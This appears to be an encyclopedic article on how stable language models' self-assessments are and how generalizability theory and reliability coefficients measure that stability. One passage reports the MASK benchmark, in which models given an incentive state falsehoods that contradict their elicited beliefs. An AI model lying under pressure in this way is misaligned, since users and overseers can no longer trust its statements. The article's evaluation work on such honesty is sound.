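# Answer Stability and the Reliability of Language Models' Self-Assessments

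## Model self-assessments and what it means for an answer to be stable

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A self-assessment is a model's description of its own confidence in an answer, the truthfulness of a statement it made, or its preferences and traits. Researchers obtain self-assessments by asking for them, and the replies can change when the question is reworded, the options are reordered, or the text is randomly generated again, even if the substance of the question stays the same. Answer stability is the degree to which a model gives the same answer when only features that should not matter change.

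People use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check, and developers have begun to act on the preferences models report. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic committed to interviewing each model about its own retirement before withdrawing it, and to publishing the answers (Hung, 2026, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*). An interview that uses only one wording does not show whether the model would answer differently if the questions were worded another way.

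### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write this probability as P(x_t | x_<t), the probability of token x_t given every token before it. Starting with the prompt, which is the text a user or researcher supplies, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

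This calculation uses everything in the prompt, including the punctuation and the order of the options, as well as any part of the answer the model has already written. If a model gives its answer before its confidence, the confidence depends on the answer it happened to give.

The two common ways to pick the token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 percent, while raising it to 2 changes them to about 47, 33 and 19 percent. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

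Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, ran models at temperature 0 where possible, but OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini accepted only temperature 1. Setting the temperature to 0 also removes only one source of variation. A model still responds differently to different prompt formats, as Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* points out.

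### How evaluators score answers

An evaluator can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by reading the letter it writes or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the letters. Ye and colleagues review studies in which these two methods sometimes give different answers.

Free-text answers have to be compared with a reference answer. A simple program can test for an exact match, but then "0.25" and "1/4" count as different answers, and a stable model looks unstable. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model, the judge, to compare the answers. In Humanity's Last Exam, where 24 percent of the questions are multiple-choice and the rest call for a short exact answer, the judge receives the question, the response and the correct answer, and decides whether the two answers match. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found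 this kind of scoring much more accurate than multiple choice as a measure of what models can generate. Judges still make mistakes, so some apparent changes in a model's answer may be changes in the grading.

### Three kinds of self-assessment

A model's **stated confidence** is the probability or label it gives in words for its answer being correct. The prompt in Humanity's Last Exam, for example, asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 100 percent. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7 percent of the exam's questions right, with a calibration error (a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 89 percent. The organisers had kept mainly questions that leading models failed, which lowers accuracy and so widens the gap. Researchers can also compute **token confidence** from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same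 Answer, Different Confidence*, for instance, take the geometric mean of those probabilities so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so an honesty evaluation needs some record of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds this record from the model's own answers. The evaluators ask neutrally three times about a proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's elicited belief. If they conflict, the evaluators label the model "no belief". A separate prompt gives the model an incentive to make a false statement, and the evaluators record a lie if its statement contradicts the elicited belief. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards,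 outside the role it had been playing, whether it had answered truthfully. Its self-reports matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of the cases in which it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

**Preferences and traits.** Hung presented eight models with 15 outcomes, including shutdown, losing memory between conversations and being free to leave a distressing interaction. Hung tested each outcome with five instruments, which are prompt formats for obtaining a preference or trait score. One instrument asks the model to choose between two described states of the world. Two others offer points for accepting a penalty that rises step by step, in numbers or in words, and record where the model stops. Another asks for an exchange rate between outcomes, and the last asks the model to predict its own next choice.

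Evaluators can check the three kinds of self-assessment against different things. They can compare a model's stated confidence with an answer key, and its honesty with the beliefs they elicit from it, although those beliefs themselves consist of model answers. Preferences have no answer key, so evaluators must rely more on whether repeated answers agree, though they can also compare preferences with the model's behaviour or with a second instrument.

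### One question in four presentations

Suppose an evaluator asks a model which moon is the largest, (A) Titan, (B) Ganymede, (C) Callisto or (D) Io, and asks for a confidence score. The correct answer is Ganymede. The table shows made-up replies to four versions of the question.

| Presentation | What changes | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | B, Ganymede | 90% |
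| Paraphrase | "largest" becomes "greatest in diameter" | B, Ganymede | 70% |
| Reordered options | Ganymede moves to A, Titan to B | B, Titan | 85% |
| Second sample | only the random draw | B, Ganymede | 80% |

The model picks the letter B every time, but the content of its answer changes once. An evaluator who compared only letters would find perfect stability and miss a possible habit of choosing the second option. Ye and colleagues describe studies of political opinion in which models showed a similar habit, favouring whichever option was labelled A. Stability therefore has to refer to the content of an answer rather than its letter.

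A model's answer can be stable even when its confidence in that answer varies. The original, the paraphrase and the second sample all yield Ganymede, but the values in the confidence column range from 70 to 90 percent.

Wording, option order and sampling run are facets, or conditions of measurement that could have been different. The table varies them one at a time, but it does not show how much each contributes. The paraphrase lowered confidence by 20 points, and a fresh draw with the same wording lowered it by 10, so part of the paraphrase's apparent effect may be chance variation between samples. Separating the effect of wording from that of sampling requires several samples for every wording and a method for splitting the total variation into variance components, one for each source.

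### Stability, accuracy, calibration and validity

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A model that named Titan in all four presentations would be perfectly stable and wrong each time, like the thermometer in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter that always reads two degrees too high. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 models without random sampling. On a set of 1,129 short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent with the original wording and 38.4 percent when each question was scored by its most common result across all the wordings. Yet the most common result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the result for the original wording on 13.9 percent of the questions, with gains and losses in accuracy almost cancelling out.

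Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the questions to which it attaches 50 percent confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows with an extreme case how little this has to do with being right: a model that always answers wrongly and always gives 0 percent confidence has no calibration error at all. The two come apart in real models too. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026) Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7 percent correct, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. (The Brier score also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, so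 it is not a pure measure of calibration.)

Good calibration does not guarantee stable confidence. For example, a model might answer 140 of 200 questions correctly. Under one prompt, it gives 90 percent confidence on 100 questions and gets 90 of them right, and it gives 50 percent confidence on the other 100 and gets 50 right. Under a second prompt, it gives the same answers but with 70 percent confidence on all 200. The calibration error is zero under both prompts, yet the confidence on every question has changed by 20 percentage points. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) therefore measure robustness to prompt wording separately in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They vary the prompt, keep the cases where the answer still means the same thing, and measure the spread of the confidence scores.

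A score is valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it, and getting the same score again does not show that it does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a questionnaire on which models' self-descriptions fell into five stable, reliable factors. Four of the five predicted neither how people perceived the models' behaviour nor objective measures of that behaviour, so they are not valid as predictions of it.

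### Which changes should not matter

Whether an answer counts as stable depends on which features of a question are judged irrelevant. When researchers use paraphrases, they try to check in advance that the rewording doesn't change the question. Faghih and colleagues had one model write the paraphrases and dropped those too close to the original. They then kept a paraphrase only if a judge model found that it requested exactly the same information and a second program found that each version implied the other. Human annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked the same thing, with agreement of 92 to 98 percent depending on the dataset. Even with agreement this high, a few pairs in a hundred remain open to dispute, and a different answer to those may be correct because the question has changed.

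The paraphrase in the table shows how easily a rewording can change a question. "Largest" and "greatest in diameter" give the same answer for the four moons, but they might not for Ganymede and the planet Mercury, because Ganymede is wider and Mercury has more than twice the mass. Whether a rewording is harmless can depend on the question as well as on the words.

The order of information in a prompt raises a similar problem. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested whether a measure of model uncertainty stayed the same when the same information was presented differently. Ordinary rewriting left the measure largely unchanged, with equivalence rates of 93.8 and 100 percent, but placing the evidence before the definitions of the possible states lowered the rates to 70.8 and 81.3 percent. This can be seen as a defect, since the information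 was identical, or as a reasonable response to the prompt, since order guides any reader's interpretation. A switch from multiple choice to free text is even harder to treat as cosmetic, because a list of options allows a model to reach the answer by elimination.

Some evaluations change the prompt to see whether the answer changes. In the MASK benchmark, the neutral prompt and the pressure prompt concern the same proposition, and evaluators look for a different answer under pressure. They avoid pressure prompts that claim new evidence, because a model might then reasonably revise its belief, and a different answer would no longer point to a lie.

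Whether variation between repeated samples counts as error depends on what an evaluation measures. If a model has no preference between two outcomes, choosing each half the time is a fair report of indifference. Some methods also estimate confidence from how often repeated samples agree. An evaluator therefore has to say what the score is meant to capture before calling an answer unstable.

### The claim in two forms

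Critics argue that instability undermines self-assessments, and this claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that evaluators must measure stability before they interpret a self-assessment. Hung argues that, for preferences, researchers cannot attribute a finding to the model alone, rather than to the combination of model and prompt format, until they know how much the instrument contributes. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows a related rule for validity rather than stability, classifying each combination of model and format as valid, indeterminate or invalid before calibration.

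The strong form holds that if a model's answers are unstable, its self-assessment is uninterpretable, and nothing about its confidence, honesty or preferences follows from it. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter comes close to this when it argues that a procedure with different results on every application "cannot be measuring anything about the model". That is the extreme case, and most models change only some of their answers, so the strong form also needs a threshold for how much instability makes a self-assessment uninterpretable.

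An evaluator who finds considerable instability can report it and still draw a limited conclusion under the weak form, but not under the strong form. How much the strong form rules out depends on whether the conclusion concerns a single answer, a ranking of questions by confidence or a comparison between models. In MASK, for example, the "no belief" label rules out a conclusion about one proposition at a time, while the benchmark goes on to compare whole models.

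Ye and colleagues describe two problems in testing language models, either of which can make answers unstable. The test may be badly designed, and the model itself responds variably to context and chance. Better questions can fix a badly designed test, but if a model has no settled preference about being shut down, better wording won't produce one. In that case, the variation in its answers may be the most accurate report available.

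## How generalizability theory divides the variance in answers

Generalizability theory is a statistical framework for estimating how much each condition of measurement contributes to the variation in a set of scores. Psychologists developed it for tests of people, such as essay exams graded by several examiners. An evaluator can apply it to a language model by asking each question in several wordings and option orders and sampling several answers.

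### From a single error term to several

Classical test theory, the older framework, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, X = T + E. Everything that would change the score on another occasion goes into E. A student's essay mark may depend on both the topic and the examiner, but with only one error term a school cannot tell whether to set more topics or hire more examiners.

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963. With Harinder Nanda, they gave a full account in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020) traces the book to research done mainly in the 1960s. Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* followed in 2001. The theory uses analysis of variance to divide the error term E among its sources. But in *Coefficients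 and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2003) considers the conceptual framework more important than the statistics, since an investigator has to define the conditions over which a score should generalize.

Cronbach and colleagues argued that people who use a test score rarely care about the particular questions, examiner and day that produced it, because other choices would have served as well. They therefore replaced the true score with a universe score, the average a person would get over all acceptable conditions. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) explains that the new name reflects the fact that different users may have different sets of conditions in mind.

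An analysis starts with a G study (for "generalizability"), which collects scores under varied conditions and estimates the variance components. A D study (for "decision") then uses those components to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with more wordings and fewer samples.

### The model equation

Suppose an evaluator puts a set of multiple-choice questions to one model and asks for its confidence each time. Every question appears in several wordings, every wording appears with several option orders, and the model answers each combination several times. One question in one wording and one order is a cell. A wording here is a template that fits any question, such as "How confident are you?" or "Give the probability that your answer is correct". The stated confidence X for question q, wording w, order o and sample s is then

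X_qwos = μ + ν_q + ν_w + ν_o + ν_qw + ν_qo + ν_wo + ν_qwo + ν_s:qwo

Here μ is the model's overall average confidence, and each ν is an effect, the amount by which a score departs from what the simpler terms predict. The colon in the last term means "nested within". Sample 1 in one cell has no connection with sample 1 in another, so sample numbers have no effect of their own.

The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance:

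σ²(X) = σ²(q) + σ²(w) + σ²(o) + σ²(qw) + σ²(qo) + σ²(wo) + σ²(qwo) + σ²(s)

with σ²(s) as shorthand for the last component. The table gives made-up values for a model whose confidence runs from 0 to 1. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows the typical size of each effect in percentage points.

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, σ²(q) | 0.050 | 22 points | The model is more confident on some questions than on others |
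| Wording, σ²(w) | 0.005 | 7 points | A wording raises or lowers confidence on all questions alike |
| Order, σ²(o) | 0.002 | 4 points | An option order does the same |
| Question by wording, σ²(qw) | 0.020 | 14 points | A wording raises confidence on some questions and lowers it on others |
| Question by order, σ²(qo) | 0.010 | 10 points | An order does the same |
| Wording by order, σ²(wo) | 0 | 0 | A wording has a different effect under different orders, on all questions alike |
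| Question by wording by order, σ²(qwo) | 0 | 0 | A particular combination of wording and order suits particular questions |
| Sampling, σ²(s) | 0.040 | 20 points | Repeated answers to the identical prompt differ |

The total is 0.127, and differences between questions make up 39 percent of it.

Questions are the object of measurement in this example because the evaluator wants to know which ones the model is more confident about. Shavelson and Webb describe a principle of symmetry, due to Jean Cardinet and colleagues, by which any facet of a design can become the object of measurement. An evaluator comparing several models would make the models the object and treat the questions as a facet. In a study of preferences, the object can be the outcomes a model chooses between.

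### Relative and absolute error

An evaluator might use the confidence scores to sort the questions and send the least certain answers to a human checker. A wording that lowers confidence by 7 points on every question does no harm there, since the order of the questions stays the same. The error that matters is relative error, written δ, and it includes only the effects that differ from question to question. With n_w wordings, n_o orders and n_s samples per cell, its variance is

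σ²(δ) = σ²(qw)/n_w + σ²(qo)/n_o + σ²(qwo)/(n_w n_o) + σ²(s)/(n_w n_o n_s)

Each component shrinks in proportion to the number of conditions that the average covers. If the evaluator instead accepts every answer with a confidence above 80 percent, the uniform 7-point drop does matter, because it pushes some answers below the line. Absolute error, written Δ, is the full difference between the observed average and the universe score, and its variance includes the effects that all questions share:

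σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(w)/n_w + σ²(o)/n_o + σ²(wo)/(n_w n_o)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², uses relative error, and the dependability index, Φ, uses absolute error:

Eρ² = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(Δ)]

Absolute error includes all of relative error, so Φ can never exceed Eρ². Neither formula includes the number of questions. Adding questions makes the estimates of the variance components more precise, but it doesn't change the reliability of the confidence score for any one question. When questions are crossed with a single facet, the estimated generalizability coefficient equals Cronbach's alpha, an older and very common reliability coefficient.

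### A D study of stated confidence

With one call per question, there is no averaging to reduce the error, so the relative error variance is 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.040 = 0.070. The generalizability coefficient is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.070) = 0.42. Brennan notes that this coefficient roughly equals the correlation between two repetitions of the measurement. If the evaluator ran all the questions twice, each time with a newly drawn prompt and a single sample, the two sets of confidence scores would correlate at about 0.42.

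| Design | Calls per question | σ²(δ) | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 0.070 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| One prompt, ten samples | 10 | 0.034 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Five wordings by two orders, one sample each | 10 | 0.013 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Ten wordings, each with a different order, one sample each | 10 | 0.007 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| One prompt, unlimited samples | unlimited | 0.030 | 0.625 | 0.57 |

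Averaging ten samples of one prompt reduces the sampling component from 0.040 to 0.004. The 0.030 from the two interactions remains, because all ten samples have the same wording and the same order. The coefficient therefore cannot exceed 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.030) = 0.625, however many samples are drawn. Five wordings crossed with two orders also take ten calls, but they divide the question-by-wording component by five, the question-by-order component by two and the sampling component by ten. The relative error variance is then 0.004 + 0.005 + 0.004 = 0.013, which gives a coefficient of 0.79. The wording and order effects each add 0.001 to the absolute error variance, so the dependability index is 0.77.

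Giving each of ten wordings its own order reduces error further, because it divides all three error components by ten. This design works as a D study because the components come from an earlier, crossed study. It would be a poor G study for estimating them, since wording and order always change together and their effects can't be separated.

Classical test theory predicts a reliability of 0.88 for all of the ten-call designs, because its rule for longer tests, the Spearman–Brown formula, divides the whole error by ten regardless of which facet the extra observations vary. Brennan gives an example from a school science assessment in which a design with more observations is less reliable. Five tasks with three raters each produce 15 marks per student and have a predicted dependability index of 0.70, while ten tasks with one rater produce only 10 marks but have a predicted index of 0.80. This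 is because students' results differed much more from task to task than from rater to rater.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found a similar limit in real data from language models judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Messing calculated the usual 95 percent confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt, then checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78 percent of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for one particular judge and prompt.

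Someone who has to act on one answer may learn more from the size of the error than from a coefficient. In the example, the square root of the absolute error variance is about 28 percentage points for a single call and 12 points for five wordings, each in two orders. A stated confidence of 80 percent from one call is therefore a very rough guide to the model's average confidence on that question, although a coefficient of 0.42 still allows some sorting of questions.

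### Random and fixed facets

The figure of 0.60 for ten samples of one prompt applies when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other prompts. Wording and order are then random facets, because the evaluator treats the conditions in the study as examples of a larger set. A company whose product always sends the same prompt may only want to know how confident the model is under that prompt. It would treat wording and order as fixed facets, since its conclusion covers only the conditions it uses.

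When a facet is fixed, its interaction with the object of measurement moves from the error into the universe-score variance, as Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*. If the prompt never changes, a question that gets unusually high confidence under that prompt will get it every time, so the company can treat the excess as part of what it is measuring. In the example, the universe-score variance rises to 0.050 + 0.020 + 0.010 = 0.080 and the only remaining error is 0.004 from sampling, so the coefficient is 0.080 / 0.084 = 0.95.

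The same ten answers per question thus give a figure of 0.60 or 0.95, depending on how broadly the evaluator wants to generalize. Both figures are correct, but 0.95 does not support a claim about how confident the model is in general. Brennan adds that at least one facet has to remain random, because if every facet is fixed, there is nothing to generalize to and the error is zero by definition. Messing treats questions and prompt wordings as random but temperature and the choice of model as fixed, because evaluators usually choose the last two deliberately.

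An evaluator can easily fix a facet by accident. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls this "the problem of one". If a G study uses only one wording, it cannot estimate any wording component, and the question-by-wording variance is included in the question component. An evaluator who draws ten samples from a single prompt and applies the formulas will obtain 0.95, and the data will not show that the figure for other prompts is 0.60.

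### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every question appears under every condition of a facet, while in a nested design, each question has its own conditions. Templates for requesting confidence are easy to cross with questions, but paraphrases of the questions themselves are usually nested, because the third paraphrase of a question about moons doesn't correspond to the third paraphrase of a question about taxes. Option orders can be crossed or nested. They are crossed if the evaluator presents every question with the correct answer first, then second, and so on, and nested if the evaluator shuffles the options separately for each question.

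When wordings are nested within questions, the analysis cannot separate a wording's effect on all questions from its effect on one. In the example, the two components merge into 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025, all of which counts as relative error. With five wordings and two crossed orders, nesting the wordings lowers the generalizability coefficient from 0.79 to 0.78 and leaves the dependability index at 0.77. The loss is small because the wording component is small. It would be larger if some wordings made the model much more confident on every question, since some questions would then get more of those wordings than others. The NCME slides recommend a fully crossed G study where possible, since its components can also be used to predict the reliability of nested designs.

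### Why an interaction needs repeated samples

As with the Ganymede paraphrase, one sample per cell cannot show whether an unusually high confidence score comes from the wording or from chance. Testing for an interaction requires more samples from the same cell, which are compared with the score predicted from the averages for that question and that wording. If the new samples stay above the predicted score, the effect is due to the interaction, but if they scatter around it, the first score was sampling noise.

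Separating interaction from sampling noise matters when planning a study. Leaving option order aside, a one-sample study of the example model would give a combined component of 0.060, of which 0.020 is interaction and 0.040 is sampling noise. An evaluator who attributed all of it to sampling noise would expect a coefficient of 0.89 from ten samples of one prompt, while one who attributed all of it to interaction would expect 0.45, the same as from a single sample. The correct figure is 0.68. The split doesn't affect predictions for designs with one sample in every cell, because both parts then shrink by the same factor.

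A design with more facets can separate more of the interactions from sampling noise. If every question appears in several wordings and several orders, the orders serve as repetitions for estimating the question-by-wording component, and only the highest-order interaction is still mixed with the noise. For example, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, crossed 300 people, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods, with one score in each of the 14,400 cells, and treated the four-way interaction as part of the residual error.

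### Estimating the components

Evaluators never see the components themselves and have to estimate them from a limited number of answers. The traditional method is analysis of variance. It computes a mean square for each source, a measure of how far apart the averages for that source lie, scaled so that sampling noise alone would give every source the same expected value. Take 100 questions crossed with five wordings, with four samples per cell and no option-order effects. With the components above, the expected mean squares are:

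- within cells: σ²(s) = 0.040
- question by wording: σ²(s) + 4σ²(qw) = 0.120
- question: σ²(s) + 4σ²(qw) + 20σ²(q) = 1.120
- wording: σ²(s) + 4σ²(qw) + 400σ²(w) = 2.120

The evaluator substitutes the observed mean squares for the expected ones and solves for the components. For example, the question component is (1.120 − 0.120) / 20 = 0.050. This method doesn't assume any particular shape for the distributions, but it becomes complicated when cells contain unequal numbers of answers, as happens when a model refuses some requests.

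The subtraction can also produce a negative estimate, which is impossible for a real variance. The estimated question variance is negative when the observed mean square for questions is smaller than the one for the interaction. Shavelson and Webb attribute negative estimates to chance or to a model that does not fit the data. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing the negative value with zero, and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* still follows that practice. However, the replacement biases the estimates, and a zero can give a false impression of precision. An evaluator who sets the wording component to zero will predict that one wording is as good as ten, when the study may have included too few wordings to detect a difference.

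Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the variance components that make the observed data most probable, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimated averages. It can handle unequal cells and keeps every component at zero or above. Messing uses it through lme4, a free R package that the NCME slides also cover. According to the slides, the methods usually agree closely unless negative estimates occur. REML does not solve the problem of small samples. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) cites simulations in which maximum likelihood estimates were especially unreliable with fewer than about 30 groups, and sometimes came out as exactly zero with very few.

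Bayesian models start from a prior distribution, which describes the plausible values of each variance component before the data are seen, and return a range of values with their probabilities. The range can show that a component is probably small but could be large. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) presents such priors as a remedy for negative variance estimates, which statisticians have known about since the 1960s. The drawback is that the prior has the most influence when the data contain the least information. *Analysis of variance* makes this point about components that a single number summarizes poorly, which is usually the case with two or three wordings.

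No estimation method can get much information from a few conditions. Shavelson and Webb, who call estimation the "Achilles heel" of the theory, report simulations by Philip Smith in which stable estimates for a facet required at least eight conditions. The variance for the object of measurement remained uncertain with fewer than about 800 total observations. Averaging over two option orders may be enough in a D study, but two orders are far too few to estimate the order component in a G study because they provide only one difference.

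Some recent studies of language models have produced very uncertain estimates. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models across four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model). The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking of the models could be anything from worthless to very good. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used a Bayesian model to analyze the errors language models made when rating classroom teaching. The prompt accounted for an estimated 2 percent of the variation, which on its own would suggest that prompts hardly matter, but with only three families of prompts the 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 58 percent.

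### Yes-or-no answers

Many scores have only two values, such as right or wrong, or accept or decline. If a model says yes to a question with probability p, the sampling variance of its answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. The equation above has a single sampling component, so for yes-or-no data that component is an average over questions with very different sampling variances.

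A second difficulty is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Statisticians often work instead with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which have no such limits. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent but a probability of 95 percent only to 98 percent. A wording that has the same effect on every question in log-odds therefore looks like a question-by-wording interaction in percentages. Messing analyzed right-or-wrong answers on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, on both scales, and the share of error due to prompts rose from 2.7 percent on the probability scale to 6.1 percent on the log-odds scale.

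The usual tool for this is a generalized linear mixed model, which adds up the effects in log-odds and converts the sum into a probability. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend it to AI evaluators in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency, describes two sets of problems on which the tested models averaged about 83 percent. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about simple tables than on logic problems, but their accuracy varied more from one question to the next. The average score does not show this difference, which determines whether an evaluator should add questions or repeat them.

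Coefficients on the two scales are not comparable. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter calls reliability in log-odds idealized because it leaves out the random variation in each yes-or-no answer. When a user sees only one answer, that answer includes this variation, so its reliability is lower.

The chapter also describes two ways to handle confidence labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". The first assigns numbers to the labels and treats the gaps between them as equal. This is simple, but a wording that merely encourages the model to use higher labels will inflate the wording component. The second assumes an underlying scale of confidence with thresholds between the labels, so a change in how the model uses the labels can appear as a shift in the thresholds.

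### Are wordings interchangeable?

Treating wording as a random facet assumes that the wordings in the study are a sample from a larger population. In practice, someone writes or selects them. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test developers choose their items by expert judgment, and that nobody can sample at random from a population without a way to list its members. The same objection applies to prompts, because no one has a list of all acceptable ways to ask a question.

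Shavelson and Webb answer with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. A facet can count as random if the conditions in the study could be swapped for others outside it without changing what the evaluator expects to find. This replaces random sampling with a judgment about similarity, which an evaluator can defend or dispute for each wording. Messing says exchangeable prompts must share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning therefore does not belong in the same population as one that asks for an immediate answer, and Messing recommends treating that contrast as a separate factor in the design.

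One unsuitable prompt can greatly increase the share of error attributed to prompts. In the MMLU study, a fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that prompt, but including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of error due to prompts from 2.7 percent to 70 percent. Both figures depend on which prompts the evaluator includes as well as on the model.

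Option order is a simpler case because the population of orders is known. Four options have 24 orders, and an evaluator can draw from them at random or use all of them. If the evaluator uses all 24, the order facet is fixed and contributes no error to the average.

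## What reliability coefficients measure and how they mislead

Evaluators often report a single reliability coefficient instead of a full set of variance components. They must vary at least one facet to compute the coefficient, and it gives no information about the facets they kept fixed.

| Coefficient | What has to vary | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | The rater, wording or run, giving two sets of answers | Whether matches are due to chance |
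| Cohen's kappa | The same | How far apart two different labels are |
| Cronbach's alpha, KR-20 | The items of a test, or the wordings of a question | Shifts that affect every object equally, and errors of a judge who scores everything |
| Intraclass correlation | The occasion, wording or rater | Effects of any condition that stays the same throughout |
| Test-retest reliability | The occasion or sampling run | Effects of wording and option order |
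| Parallel-forms reliability | The version of the test | Effects of anything both versions share, such as the answer format |

None of the coefficients in the table detects an error that repeats under every condition in the study. If a model overstates its confidence by 20 points in all wordings and all samples, every coefficient can still be perfect.

### Agreement between two sets of answers

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two sets of answers match. Its meaning depends on the number of options, because random answers match on half of yes-or-no questions but only a quarter of questions with four equally likely options. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that raw agreement has no sensible zero point, since two independent raters would almost never disagree on everything.

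Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept its usual rate for each label. Suppose a model labels its confidence "high" or "low" on 100 questions under two wordings, and the labels match on 90 of them. If each wording produces "high" half the time, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each produces "high" 90 percent of the time, p_e rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44, even though the number of matches is the same.

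Hayes and Krippendorff also criticize kappa for favouring raters who use the labels at different rates. For example, two wordings might give the same label on 60 of 100 questions, with the first giving "high" 60 times. Kappa is 0.13 if the second gives "high" 70 times, but 0.26 if it gives "high" only 30 times, even though the wordings then differ more in how often they give "high".

"Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data" (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can count a disagreement as smaller when the ratings are close on the scale. In the paper's example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when it took the order of the points into account and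 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated labels. When a model rates its confidence as low, medium or high, the evaluator also has to choose whether alpha should take the order into account.

### Consistency across items, occasions and forms

Cronbach's alpha applies to numerical scores. For M items it is

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − Σσ²_j / σ²_X)

where σ²_j is the variance of item j across the objects and σ²_X is the variance of the total score. In a study of stated confidence, the objects can be questions and the "items" can be wordings. In a personality questionnaire for models, the objects are usually the models and the items are the statements they rate. KR-20, short for Kuder–Richardson formula 20, is the same coefficient for items scored 0 or 1.

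Alpha measures consistency rather than agreement. If a model gives confidences of 90, 70 and 50 percent to three questions under one wording and 60, 40 and 20 percent under another, alpha is a perfect 1 even though no two values match. Alpha also describes the reliability of the total or average over all wordings, not of a single wording. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an alpha of 0.80 for the average of five wordings corresponds to a reliability of only 0.44 for one.

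The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of total variance that lies between the objects. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, use a version for people tested in two sessions:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

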